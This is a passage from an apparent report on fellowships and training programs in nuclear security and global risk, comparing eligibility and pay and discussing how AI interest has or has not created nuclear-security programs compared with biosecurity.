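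| James Martin Center summer fellowship | Nonproliferation and disarmament | 10 | Undergraduates from Middlebury and partner universities |
| NNSA graduate fellowship | Nuclear security, including weapons | 72 in the 2025–26 class | US citizens in graduate school or recently graduated |
| CSIS Nuclear Scholars | Nuclear weapons policy | At least 26 | Graduate students and young professionals |
| Stanton fellowship at RAND | Nuclear security | Up to 2 | Doctoral students, postdocs and junior faculty |
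| Cambridge master's degree | Global risks and how they interact | About 30 in its first class | University graduates |

The conditions are stricter than the table suggests. Stanford University required SERI's fellows to also be students there the following year, so a senior could apply only if they were staying for a master's. CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* accepts people with less than seven years' professional experience, but they must attend in Washington every month for six months. Doctoral students who want the Stanton fellowship need a well-defined dissertation topic in nuclear security and three approved chapters, according to the American Nuclear Society. The fellowship pays $66,000 for a year of mostly independent research.

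American graduate students interested in nuclear weapons had several options, including the NNSA fellowship, but undergraduates at European universities had almost none. The fellowship advertised a salary of $68,200 to $80,200 for the class starting in June 2027, according to PNNL's *NNSA Graduate Fellowship Program*. Only SERI and the Cambridge degree were clearly open to people who wanted to study climate change as a threat to civilization.

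### Is nuclear security following biosecurity?

Biosecurity regained its summer places largely because AI organizations added it to their programs. Nuclear security has a similar connection to AI, and some people in the field want to make greater use of it. Gross urges nuclear specialists to work with AI safety researchers on early-warning systems, where automation could leave people too little time to judge whether an attack is real. He points out that after the Cold War, arms control scholars kept their funding by presenting their expertise as a way to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons.

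Young researchers have already started working on the overlap between AI and nuclear risk. In the CSIS class, Dominic Brennan studies how AI decision-making could affect the security of civilian nuclear facilities. Ryan Nesselrodt, a physicist, helped a member of Congress prepare amendments on plutonium production and on AI's potential to affect nuclear escalation.

So far, however, the connection between AI and nuclear risk has produced research topics but no new programs. There is no known nuclear counterpart to the AIxBio fellowships at ERA or Pivotal. XLab, which covers both subjects, had already accepted nuclear projects in 2023, so its places for nuclear research did not originate from the interest in AI, though that interest may have helped to protect them.

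One likely reason is that Coefficient Giving asked for more biosecurity training and paid for much of it, but has made no comparable request for nuclear security. Another is that private organizations can build some of the defenses against pathogens, while governments own the systems that control nuclear weapons. Outsiders can study how AI might make these systems more dangerous, but they need official cooperation to change anything and often need a security clearance to see the details.

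AI is also creating demand for nuclear security staff, for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. Data centers need electricity, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all signed agreements for nuclear power. Participants in the Stimson Center's roundtable expected total security jobs to grow if companies build many small reactors, especially jobs protecting the control systems from cyberattacks. Those jobs would attract engineers and guards to the nuclear industry, but they would not include work on arms control after New START or on how to survive a nuclear winter.
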